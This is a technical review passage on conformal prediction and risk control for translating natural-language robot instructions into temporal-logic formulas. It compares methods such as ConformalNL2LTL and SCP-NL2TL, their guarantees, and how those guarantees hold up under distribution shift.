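During calibration, people type in a correct piece when the models fail to sample one, but ConformalNL2LTL doesn't let its users do the same. Adding a "something else" option, similar to option E in KnowNo, would let them. But at q̂ = 1, every set would include this option, so no set would be a singleton and the program would have to ask at every step. The rule that Noorani and colleagues use to limit their "Everything Else" label could reduce the number of questions.

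### Results on delivery tasks

Sundarsingh and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a robot moves objects, visits places or takes photos. They rated 365 of them easy (at most two atomic propositions), 440 medium (three or four) and 195 hard (more than four). A medium example is "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1".

GPT-4o was the main model and DeepSeek-V3 the second, and each was sampled ten times per step. The researchers did ten runs for each target, drawing 200 scenarios for calibration and 20 for testing in each run, and checked the finished formulas by hand. They also repeated the experiment without the second model.

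| Target | Models | Success rate | Steps with a question to a person | Formulas with at least one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Both | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | GPT-4o only | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | Both | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 97% | GPT-4o only | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | Both | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 99% | GPT-4o only | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.54% |

The success rates are all within a percentage point of the targets. With 200 test translations, chance alone can move a 95% success rate by about three points either way. The second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a person from 36.5% to 4% at the 99% target. With both models, no formulas needed a person at the 95% target.

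The exact figures are somewhat doubtful. An average over ten runs of 20 translations should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24% are not, and the paper doesn't explain why. The results for GPT-4o alone are also identical to those in the 2025 version, which had 50 test scenarios per run, although Sundarsingh and colleagues describe the test data in both set-ups as the same. Still, neither oddity could plausibly explain a ninefold drop in the number of formulas that needed a person's help.

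The program also asked for help more often when it drew fewer samples. Using GPT-4o alone with a 95% target, Sundarsingh and colleagues reduced the number of samples, m, from ten to five. The success rate stayed at about 95%, but the share of steps with a question rose from 3.41% to 4.71%, and the share of formulas with at least one question rose from 30% to 58%.

Chance probably explains much of this increase. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time. With ten samples, that answer must appear at least twice to stay in the set, which happens in about 9% of cases. With five samples, it must appear only once, which happens in about 23%. But more samples require more queries, and the ten pieces of the monument formula, including the final slash, already take 100 queries to the main model.

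### Comparison with translators that never ask

Sundarsingh and colleagues also tested several methods on 182 of the tasks without letting any of them ask for help:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's most frequent piece at each step, without conformal prediction | 87.4% |
| Lang2LTL with added examples | 82.87% |
| Lang2LTL with its original examples | 53.53% |
| nl2spec | 73.16% |
| CMAS | 88% |

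Lang2LTL finds the phrases that refer to places and objects, replaces them with placeholders and then translates the sentence. Nl2spec translates parts of the sentence first and normally lets a user correct those translations, but the researchers switched this feature off. CMAS plans directly from the instruction without producing a formula.

None of these methods lets the user set a target success rate. ConformalNL2LTL's 99.24% overstates how much better it translates than Lang2LTL, because it had help from a second model and, for 4% of formulas, from a person. The fairer comparison, 87.4% against 82.87%, shows a modest advantage for building formulas piece by piece. CMAS did about as well as the uncalibrated translator, so translating into a formula did not in itself make the robot's plans more accurate.

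Both percentages are averages of the success rates on easy, medium and hard tasks, with each difficulty level weighted equally, according to the breakdown in the 2025 version. Counting every task equally instead gives about 90% for the uncalibrated translator and 85% for Lang2LTL. The uncalibrated translator was right on 97.18% of easy tasks, 89.34% of medium ones and 75.67% of hard ones.

The high baseline also depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.2 still mistranslated 50% to 65% of instructions into LTL, depending on their difficulty, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt. Their instructions came from a public benchmark with its own labelling conventions, so the two sets of results cannot be used to compare the models.

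### Misplaced brackets and invented propositions

Most of the mistakes that Sundarsingh and colleagues found were misplaced brackets, as in the monument example. They suggest prefix notation, which writes each operator before the things it applies to and needs no brackets. The correct monument formula would be

◇ ∧ monument_3 ∧ photo □ monument_3

and the wrong one

∧ ◇ ∧ monument_3 photo □ monument_3

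In prefix notation, the two formulas differ in their first symbol. The model can no longer misplace brackets, but it still has to determine what "eventually" applies to before it writes anything else. This notation might reduce the errors, but the researchers did not test it, and it would require new prompts.

The other common mistake was a meaningless proposition that followed the naming rules. The program can reject "pick_box_1" because the rules require "p_box_1". But "picture_3" has the right form for a place or object, even if the instruction mentions no picture. The program has no list of what is in the robot's surroundings, so it cannot check whether "picture_3" exists. For a robot with such a list, the object check from LAP could remove some of these names, with the same risk of rejecting a correct synonym.

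### Asking people about fragments

A person helping KnowNo chooses between actions, such as putting the plastic or the metal bowl in the microwave, while a person helping ConformalNL2LTL may have to choose whether ")" or "∧" comes next in "◇(monument_3 ∧ photo". To answer correctly, they have to know LTL, imagine how the formula would continue after each symbol, and work out which continuation matches the instruction. Someone who can do this could probably write the formula themselves.

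The person also has to notice when the correct piece is missing, which is harder than picking it from a list. The proof's assumption that people always answer correctly is therefore less plausible here than for household actions.

Using the second model reduces the harm from people's wrong answers because people are rarely asked. If people gave a wrong answer in half of the formulas that required their help, the success rate at the 99% target would fall by up to 18 percentage points with GPT-4o alone and up to two with both models. Even a two-point drop is twice the 1% failure rate that the user agreed to.

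An alternative is to ask about whole formulas through examples of behaviour. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system that shows people traces, or sequences of events, and asks them to accept or reject each one. Each answer rules out the candidate formulas that disagree with it. In tests on five sets of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods and reduced the work of checking by a factor of up to 10.83.

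For the monument instruction, a trace might show a robot that starts in the car park, drives to monument 3, takes a photo and stays there. This trace satisfies the correct formula but violates the wrong one, so the person can eliminate the wrong formula by answering "yes", without reading any LTL. If each trace splits the remaining candidates in half, three answers are enough to choose among eight formulas. The correct formula still has to be among the candidates, and ConformalNL2LTL's proof would not apply without changes, because the options would be whole formulas instead of pieces.

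## Accepting or withholding a single translated formula

Unlike ConformalNL2LTL, *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) does not need a person available to answer questions. It can use any translator to write one complete formula, and a separate program then either passes the formula to the planner or withholds it.

One objection to prediction sets is that a planner can execute only one formula. Coverage also doesn't limit how often the executed formula is wrong. Suppose the sets of candidate formulas contain the correct one for 95% of instructions, but the top candidate is wrong for 40%. A planner that takes the top candidate will execute a wrong formula 40% of the time, even though the coverage guarantee holds.

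The objection applies less to ConformalNL2LTL, which asks people questions to reduce each set to one choice. If they answer correctly, at most a fraction ε of instructions can end in a wrong formula. But if nobody is available to choose, the planner can't use a set of several formulas.

### Joint risk and the error rate among accepted formulas

Wang and colleagues limit the joint risk, the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong. This probability covers all instructions, but a withheld formula adds nothing to it because it is not accepted. The user sets a risk budget, the highest joint risk they will tolerate.

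The error rate among accepted formulas is a different quantity:

error rate among accepted formulas = joint risk / share of formulas accepted

If the program accepts 40 of 100 formulas and 10 of those 40 are wrong, the joint risk is 10%, but 25% of the formulas that reach the planner are wrong (10% / 40%). The limit on a robot's unassisted errors, ε / P(singleton), has the same form. A program that withholds every formula has a joint risk of zero, so joint risk means little without the acceptance rate.

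### Choosing the threshold

The calibration rule comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022). *Conformal Risk Control* extends conformal prediction from one kind of error, a prediction set that omits the correct answer, to any bounded loss that never increases as the method becomes more cautious. In one test, they calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut to miss, on average, at most 10% of each polyp's pixels. The share it missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

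For translation, the loss is 1 if the program accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise. The method works as follows:

1. The developers run the translator on n instructions with known correct formulas and mark each translation as right or wrong.
2. The program gives each translation a score from 0 to 1, which is higher for more doubtful translations.
3. For each possible threshold, the developers compute R̂, the share of all n translations that are wrong and score at or below the threshold.
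4. They choose the highest threshold for which (n/(n+1))·R̂ + 1/(n+1) is no larger than the risk budget.
5. In use, the program accepts a formula if its score is at or below the threshold.

If k of the accepted calibration translations are wrong, R̂ is k/n and the expression in step 4 simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1). As in ordinary conformal prediction, the rule counts the new case as one more error. With n = 200 and a budget of 10%, k can be at most 19, because 20/201 is 9.95% and 21/201 is 10.4%.

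Here is a made-up calibration set of 200 translations, 90 of them wrong. The scores take only five values, to keep the table short.

| Accept scores up to | Formulas accepted | Wrong ones among them | Corrected risk | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 4 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 0.10 | 55 | 11 | 6.0% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 74 | 19 | 9.95% | 26% |
| 0.20 | 92 | 28 | 14.4% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 90 | 45.3% | 45% |

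A user with a 10% budget gets a threshold of 0.15. The program then accepts about 37% of formulas, and about a quarter of those are wrong.

### Why the rule keeps to the budget

In the proof, we pool the new translation with the 200 from calibration. If the 201 are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. We can therefore hold out each translation in turn, set the threshold from the other 200, and count how often the rule accepts a wrong held-out translation.

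If the rule accepts a wrong translation when we hold it out, that translation's score is at or below the threshold. The rule allows at most 19 of the other wrong translations to score at or below it, so the held-out one must be among the 20 lowest-scoring of the 201. The probability that the rule accepts a wrong new translation is therefore at most 20/201, just under the 10% budget. The bound also holds when scores tie.

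Like KnowNo's basic guarantee, this one is marginal, so joint risk can stay above the budget with one fixed threshold. This happened in parts of the paper's drift test, even where nothing had drifted.

The proof works because raising the threshold can only add accepted errors, but the error rate among accepted formulas can rise or fall. If 4 of the first 20 accepted formulas are wrong, the rate is 20%, and it falls to 13% if the next ten are all correct. A rule that picks the highest threshold with an acceptable rate may therefore pick one where the rate is low only by chance in the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can miss its target by almost any amount with losses that can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

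*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. A loss that moves in only one direction makes the chosen threshold stable when one example is removed, and this stability controls the risk. Other stable rules can therefore have guarantees. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the error rate among accepted answers. They give an exact counterexample to an earlier rule for controlling it. Their method starts from a threshold that separate data has shown to be safe, then loosens it by a limited number of calibration examples. It helped little when the starting threshold had only a small safety margin.

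### The lowest budget that calibration can certify

Even if the program accepts none of the wrong translations in a calibration set of size n, the corrected risk is still 1/(n + 1). With 200 calibration translations, the risk budget therefore cannot be set below about 0.5%.

Tied scores raise this minimum because the program has to accept or withhold all translations with the same score together. If L₀ of the translations with the lowest score are wrong, the lowest certifiable budget is

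(L₀ + 1) / (n + 1)

In the made-up example, four of the 30 translations with the lowest score are wrong, so the minimum is 5/201, or about 2.5%. With a 2% budget, the program would withhold every formula. Developers can work this out before deploying the system.

Wang and colleagues suggest collecting more calibration data, but this helps only if few translations share the lowest score. One of their scores measures agreement among five samples, so it has only five possible values. With 600 calibration translations, the lowest certifiable budget for this score was 27.0%, which means that 161 translations had perfect agreement but were wrong. Doubling the calibration set would roughly double that number, so the lowest certifiable budget would barely change.

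### Translating back and sampling again

The program does not need access to the translator's probabilities. For its first score, GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English without being given the instruction. GPT-5.4 compares this translation with the instruction and rates their match from 0 to 100 on logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average rating as a fraction of 100.

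One example is in signal temporal logic (STL), which can attach time intervals to operators. The instruction was that prop_2 must be true if prop_1 is, and that "this scenario has to always hold" from 3 to 12 time units. With an arrow for "if … then", the translator wrote

□[3,12] (prop_1 → prop_2)

but the labelled formula was

□ (prop_1 → □[3,12] prop_2)

In the translator's version, the rule applies only between 3 and 12 time units from the start. In the labelled version, it always applies, and whenever prop_1 is true, prop_2 must hold from 3 to 12 units later. The judge's ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68 gave a score of 0.318, and the program withheld the formula. The label is debatable, though, since "this scenario" could refer to the whole condition.

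The second score measures disagreement among translations. The program samples five translations, groups those with the same meaning, and subtracts the largest group's share from one. Wang and colleagues average the two scores.

The next table shows how well the scores detect errors. Each figure is the probability that a wrong translation gets a higher score than a right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SpaTiaL is a temporal logic with spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlapping".

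| Language and translator | Back-translation | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.706 |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 0.693 | 0.606 | 0.712 |
| SpaTiaL, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.920 |

The scores complement each other because checking for agreement misses mistakes that the translator repeats across samples. On STL, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when all five samples agreed, compared with 77.8% when they disagreed. Within the agreeing group, back-translation distinguished right from wrong translations only slightly better than chance, at 0.600.

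Repeated mistakes are common in other tasks too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions that a model answered wrongly in the same way every time. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, and a detector based on agreement scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on them. But different models seldom shared them. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI models for translation, back-translation and judging on STL and LTL, so a judge from another company might catch more errors.

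Whether back-translation is better than showing a judge the instruction and the formula together is less clear. On STL, the direct comparison scored 0.630, almost the same as back-translation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four other formal languages. Back-translation beat a direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points, averaged over right and wrong specifications, and by 4.2 to 6.0 points when the direct judge received the same guidance about what to look for. In a variant where the back-translation judge also saw the specification, the advantage over the guided direct judge shrank as judges got stronger and nearly vanished with the strongest. A strong judge may explain why Wang and colleagues found so little difference on STL.

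### How well the budget held

Wang and colleagues tested the combined score on STL at six budgets from 5% to 30%. They divided the instructions into three tiers by the number of atomic propositions in the correct formula. Each tier had 200 calibration and 150 test translations, and they averaged the results over 100 random splits. For comparison, they also set a threshold on the same scores with the usual quantile rule for coverage. The table shows the joint risk at two of the budgets.

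| Propositions | Accept everything | Risk control, 10% budget | Coverage rule, 10% | Risk control, 20% budget | Coverage rule, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 42.3% | 6.9% | 32.6% | 19.0% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 9.7% | 32.9% | 19.2% | 29.6% |
| 4 or more | 55.1% | 9.4% | 37.3% | 18.4% | 23.3% |

Across all 18 combinations of tier and budget, risk control never exceeded the budget by more than 0.1 percentage points, though it withheld every formula in the simplest tier at the 5% budget. The coverage rule clearly exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18 combinations. Because a stricter coverage target requires a looser threshold, the coverage rule's joint risk in the hardest tier was 48.5% at the 5% budget and 18.3% at the 30% budget.

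This comparison shows that a coverage threshold is unsuitable for deciding whether to accept a formula, but it is not evidence against KnowNo or ConformalNL2LTL, which use the threshold to decide when to ask. The paper's appendix also reports the STL results as counts of wrong formulas, and the rates implied by these counts differ from the reported percentages by up to about five points at the 10% budget. In both versions, risk control stays close to or below the budget, while the coverage rule far exceeds it.

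With the three tiers merged and a 10% budget, the program accepted only 34.7% of STL translations and withheld the rest. Up to 29% of the accepted translations could be wrong (0.10/0.347), compared with 47% of all translations.

Wang and colleagues give two reference points for the acceptance rate. If a translator has an error rate p, a perfect score would let the program accept a share 1 − p + budget of the formulas, while a useless score would let it accept budget/p. On STL these come to about 63% and 21%, so the combined score achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement. The first expression includes the budget because the program chooses the loosest threshold, so even with a perfect score it would accept wrong formulas until it had used up the budget.

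On LTL, the program accepted no translations at a 10% budget when the tiers were merged. GPT-5.2 mistranslated 64.9% of the simplest instructions, and nearly all of these errors were confused operators or misplaced brackets in formulas that still read plausibly. When Wang and colleagues calibrated each tier separately, only the simplest tier remained unusable at 10%. But a tier depends on the number of propositions in the correct formula, which is unavailable to a deployed system. Separate thresholds would require groups that the system can identify from the instruction or its own translation.

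Selection worked much better with the fine-tuned SpaTiaL translator. At the 10% budget, the program accepted 88.9% of the translator's formulas overall. In the hardest tier, withholding about 23% of formulas reduced the joint risk from 30.9% to 8.8%, so nearly all the withheld formulas must have been wrong.

### When the labels disagree

The STL and LTL instructions come from *NL2TL* (2023), a dataset of about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. The dataset pairs 114 instructions with conflicting formulas, which limits how well any translator or score can perform. If the translator writes the same formula for both copies of such an instruction, the formula can be right for one copy and wrong for the other, but a score that depends only on the instruction and the formula will be the same for both.

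These duplicates are too few to account for most of the errors, but they may be a sign of a wider problem with labelling conventions. A much smaller T5 model, fine-tuned on the dataset, is wrong only about 2% of the time, while GPT-5.2 gets nearly half of the STL formulas wrong after seeing 20 examples. T5 has probably learned how this dataset resolves ambiguous phrasing, and some of GPT-5.2's "errors" may be reasonable readings that the dataset labels differently. For a real user, the relevant labels are those that match what the user means.

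### What happens to a withheld formula

ConformalNL2LTL and SCP-NL2TL offer the user different bargains:

| | ConformalNL2LTL | SCP-NL2TL |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee limits | Wrong formulas and stopped translations together | Accepted wrong formulas only |
| Person needed during translation | Yes, if several pieces remain | No |
| Access to the translator | Builds the formula piece by piece | Needs only finished formulas |
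| With a weak translator | Asks more questions | Withholds more formulas |

With a 5% target failure rate, ConformalNL2LTL has to produce a correct formula for at least 95% of instructions, whereas SCP-NL2TL can meet a 5% target by withholding every formula. SCP-NL2TL suits a system that can safely do nothing, or one where nobody who knows LTL is available.

When the program withholds a formula, the robot still has no translation of the instruction. It could try another translator, but each attempt can add another full error budget to the total risk, as retries can in S-ATLAS. If two translators each have a 10% budget and the robot uses the second whenever the program withholds the first one's formula, the total risk can reach 20%.

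Another option is to translate the formula back into English and show it to the user. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) does this for STL formulas, letting the user accept each one or say what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. With a language model standing in for the user, Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy on 500 expert-written requirements rose from 89.0% to 99.2%, with an average of one correction per five requirements. Experts judged 629 of 634 accepted formulas to be correct.

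Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, and most of the unresolved sessions involved small models. In one example, a model with 3 billion parameters repeated the same incomplete formula from the fourth round to the tenth, although the user restated the missing requirements each time. Users accepted a formula in all 40 sessions with Qwen3.8-27B.

The method has no conformal guarantee, and using the method after SCP-NL2TL would not extend the risk budget to the revised formulas. This is because the calibration data contain only first attempts, whereas a revised formula follows a conversation about a translation that the program has already flagged as doubtful. To cover revisions, the developers would have to calibrate on whole conversations, including the user's decision to accept.

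## Exchangeability and what happens when conditions change

All the guarantees described so far assume that new scenarios are exchangeable with the calibration scenarios, meaning that the scenarios the developers label differ only by chance from those the robot meets later. After a distribution shift, the prediction sets can miss the correct option far more often than the user agreed to. The robot won't necessarily ask for more help, because the basic method doesn't check whether conditions have changed.

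### Changes that break the assumption

A new room preserves exchangeability if it is chosen in the same way as the calibration rooms. If the developers calibrate in 400 randomly chosen kitchens, another randomly chosen kitchen is one more draw from the same distribution, but a garage is not. The same distinction applies to tasks and equipment. In S-ATLAS, Wang and colleagues define a scenario by the number of robots, their skills, the mission, the number of time steps allowed and the environment. A developer who calibrates with teams of three robots and later adds a fourth has changed the distribution, even if the team works in the same house on the same kinds of mission.

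Phrasing matters because the language model works from text. Suppose the developers write the calibration instructions themselves, such as "Put the Coke in the top drawer", but the robot's owner says "stick that in the drawer, would you". The model will tend to assign lower confidence to the correct option than it did in calibration, so that option will fall below the cut-off more often.

A different user may also mean something else by the same words. In an example from Sundarsingh and colleagues, a robot has to take pass 4 from house 4 to office 1, and must keep out of region 5 "until you reach street 4 while delivering" the pass. Write D for the delivery, ◇(house_4 ∧ ◇(p_pass_4 ∧ ◇(office_1 ∧ pd))). The instruction then has two readings:

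(¬region_5 U street_4) ∧ D

¬region_5 U (street_4 ∧ D)

The robot may deliver the pass before reaching street 4 if D is outside the brackets, but must reach street 4 first if D is inside. Sundarsingh and colleagues labelled the formula with D outside as correct. If another user means the stricter reading, the translator can produce the labelled formula and still be wrong.

Developers can also cause a shift by changing the model, the prompt, the number of samples, or even just the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with a coverage target of 90% and the same nonconformity score as KnowNo. The deployed models ran in a compressed four-bit form at a temperature of 0.5. (Lower temperatures make a model's probabilities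 more extreme.) Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used other combinations of compression and temperature, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

In the microwave example, suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the metal bowl 0.70 and the plastic bowl 0.30, and the cut-off is 0.21. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and renormalises them, so the metal bowl now gets 0.84 and the plastic bowl 0.16. The order is the same, but only the metal bowl passes the old cut-off, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

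Doula and Mühlhäuser found the failures mostly at low temperatures, and heavy compression made them worse. The effect varied a lot between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. They didn't test robots, but a developer who compresses a model to fit a robot's onboard computer makes the same kind of change.

Finally, a robot can change its own conditions. If it always puts the cups in one cupboard, it changes the scenes that its language model will later read about. If it has asked a person about drawers five times, that person may start naming the drawer. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of feedback in a simulation without language models, in which a car drives near a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches.

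The car's planner used conformal prediction to draw a region around the pedestrian's predicted path, with a coverage target of 90%. The first region was very large, so the car kept its distance and the pedestrian hardly reacted. Recalibrating on 1,000 of these runs gave a much smaller region. The car then drove closer, the pedestrian moved out of the way, and coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds. Each recalibration used new data, but those data came from the pedestrian's reactions to the previous plan.

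### How far coverage can fall

Let P be the distribution of the calibration scenarios and Q the distribution of the scenarios in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scenarios in common. For a fixed threshold, one such event is that the prediction set contains the correct option. Its probability can therefore differ between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives

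coverage in use ≥ 1 − ε − TV(P, Q)

provided that the new scenarios are independent of the calibration set.

Suppose a robot has 85% coverage in the kitchen, but one request in ten now comes from the garage, where its prediction sets always miss the correct option. The distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.1, so the bound guarantees at least 75% coverage. The actual coverage is 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%, which is close to the bound.

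In other cases the bound is useless. If a translator is calibrated on delivery tasks and used for communication tasks, the distance is 1 because no scenario belongs to both groups, and the bound allows coverage as low as zero. The argument also works with the distributions of the nonconformity scores, which can be close even when the scenarios have nothing in common. But developers need labelled scenarios from the new conditions to measure the new scores, and with enough of those they could recalibrate instead.

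### Translating unfamiliar kinds of task

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this situation with ConformalNL2LTL. They calibrated on their delivery and transport tasks as before, then tested on 200 scenarios of three other types:

- communication, such as sending sensor data once another agent has confirmed
- interaction with people, such as playing a happy animation and answering a question
- exploration, such as switching to an exploration mode if the map is still uncertain

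The prompts contained naming rules for the new atomic propositions. The mix of easy, medium and hard tasks was close to that of the original dataset, so a change in that mix doesn't explain the results.

| Target | Success, familiar tasks | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Steps with a question, familiar | Steps with a question, unfamiliar | Formulas with a question, familiar | Formulas with a question, unfamiliar |
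|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 79.5% | 0% | 0.37% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 80.5% | 0.279% | 0.40% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 84.5% | 0.378% | 0.67% | 4% | 6% |

The success rate fell between 14.5 and 16.5 percentage points below the target. By the total variation bound, the two score distributions must therefore be at least about 0.165 apart, subject to the sampling error of 200 translations. Raising the target from 95% to 99% lowered the allowed failure rate from 5% to 1%, but the actual failure rate fell only from 20.5% to 15.5%.

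More worryingly, the help rate rose far less than the failure rate. At the 99% target, failures became about 20 times as common, while the share of steps with a question rose only from 0.378% to 0.67%. In 200 translations, these rates correspond to 31 failures and 12 formulas with a question. Even if all 12 of those formulas failed, the other 19 failures occurred without a request for help. At the 95% target, the same calculation gives at least 34 such failures out of 41.

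The translator asks for help when several answers pass the cut-off in both models, but unfamiliar tasks don't necessarily make the models' answers more varied. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that in most of the errors, the correct piece was missing from the prediction set of one or both models. The second model may have contributed to some of these errors. If only the main model's set contained the correct piece, taking the intersection removed it before a person could see it.

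Some of the failures may be harmless, since the program stops without producing a formula when the two sets have nothing in common, but the paper doesn't separate these cases from wrong formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues consider the performance reasonable given how different the tasks were, and 80% is far above the bound. But a user who had asked for 99% would have no sign that the translator was failing about one time in six.

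### Reweighting the calibration data

If the new conditions contain the same kinds of request in different proportions, developers can give more weight to the calibration scenarios that resemble the new ones. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set out the method and its limits for text. Let r(x) be the probability of context x in the new conditions divided by its probability in calibration. For a new context x, the i-th calibration score gets the weight

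r(xᵢ) / (r(x₁) + … + r(x_N) + r(x))

The remaining weight, that of the new scenario, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − ε. If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose the ten lowest scores in the made-up calibration set of 20 come from clear requests and the ten highest from vague ones, and that 80% of requests in the new home are vague. Vague requests are now 1.6 times as common as in calibration, and clear ones 0.4 times as common. With ε = 15%, weighting the scores by these ratios raises the threshold from 0.79 to 0.88. The cut-off therefore falls from 0.21 to 0.12, and the robot asks for help more often.

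The developers need to know the ratio r. They can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to distinguish calibration contexts from new ones, since a context the classifier confidently assigns to the new conditions must have a high ratio. Lin and colleagues warn that this is unreliable for prompts because they vary in too many ways for the classifier to learn the ratios well.

Large ratios can also make the threshold infinite, so that the robot has to keep every option. This happens if the weights of the 20 calibration scenarios add up to 20 and the new request is more than about 3.5 times as common as before, because over 15% of the total weight is then at infinity. For a task type that never occurred in calibration, the ratio has no finite value. Reweighting can't supply missing calibration examples, so it wouldn't have helped ConformalNL2LTL on communication tasks.

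Lin and colleagues try to adapt the method to language models by converting each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and estimating the ratios from these vectors. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that a single unusual prompt can't produce an infinite threshold. On the MMLU question benchmark, this gave more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction, especially after large shifts.

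The guarantee of Tibshirani's method also requires that the distribution of correct answers for a given context stay the same. If a new user interprets "while" differently, the correct answers can change even though the distribution of instructions does not. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so reweighting leaves the threshold unchanged.

In 2023 Rina Foygel Barber, Tibshirani and others proposed a version for cases in which nobody can estimate the ratios. The developers choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration scenario in advance, and the new scenario gets a weight of 1:

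weight of the i-th score = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N + 1)

For example, they might reduce a scenario's weight by 1% for each request that has come in since. The threshold then follows slow changes in the home, but old scenarios soon count for almost nothing. However long the record, the weights add up to less than 99, so more than 1% of the total is always at infinity and a target failure rate of 1% or less is impossible.

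This version doesn't restore the full 1 − ε coverage. Lin and colleagues explain that the possible loss of coverage depends on the weights and on the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data, a distance that can't be estimated without the correct answers. Choosing good weights is still mostly guesswork.

### Thresholds that allow for a range of conditions

Another approach is to raise the threshold until it is high enough for every condition the robot might meet. If the developers can list the conditions and collect labelled scenarios under each one, this is easy. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately for each combination of model settings c and use the highest threshold:

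q̂ = max(q̂₁, …, q̂_C)

Coverage is then at least 1 − ε in each of the listed settings, but the robot asks for help too often in most of them.

Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed a method that needs no list. The developers instead specify how far the distribution of scores may move, as measured by an f-divergence:

D_f(Q‖P) = average of f(Q/P) over outcomes drawn from P

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. Suppose the divergence is at most ρ. A threshold with coverage β in calibration conditions may have a lower coverage z in the new ones. Grouping all outcomes into "covered" and "missed" can't increase the divergence, so z has to satisfy

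β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

The smallest z that does so is the worst-case coverage. The developers raise β until this worst case is 1 − ε, then calibrate for coverage β.

The total variation distance is the f-divergence with f(t) = |t − 1|/2. For this distance, the condition reduces to |z − β| ≤ ρ, so the developers calibrate at a failure rate of ε − ρ. With the 20 made-up scores and ε = 15%, allowing for a distance of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.79 to 0.88, and allowing for 0.10 raises it to 0.95. At a distance of 0.15, the threshold is infinite.

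On unfamiliar tasks, ConformalNL2LTL's coverage was 79.5% against a 95% target, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.155 from the calibration conditions. That is about three times the 5% failure rate the user accepted, and no finite threshold protects against every shift of that size in total variation. A finite threshold is possible if the shift is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(t) = t ln t. The same fall in coverage requires a divergence of at least 0.148, and guarding against all shifts of that size means calibrating at a failure rate of about 0.1%. This takes around 1,000 calibration scenarios, five times as many as Sundarsingh and colleagues used. Even that might not be enough, because no threshold can add a correct piece that neither model has sampled. Sundarsingh and colleagues leave robust conformal prediction to future work.

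The main difficulty is choosing ρ. If it is too small, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if it is too large, the robot asks about everything. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the distance the threshold has to allow for. It studies a simulated vehicle, again without language models, that has to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor. The other vehicles' speeds and destinations differ from those in calibration.

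Their planner watches the other vehicles briefly and measures their average sideways speed. A generative model, trained on data from several environments, then produces artificial calibration scores for traffic of that kind. The threshold is

robust threshold = ordinary threshold + Δ(ρ)

where Δ(ρ) allows for the remaining difference between the artificial scores and the real ones. Rahaman and colleagues estimate ρ from a few real runs in the new environment or, if they have none, from runs in the most similar environments. They measure it with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the scores move and not just on how often they differ.

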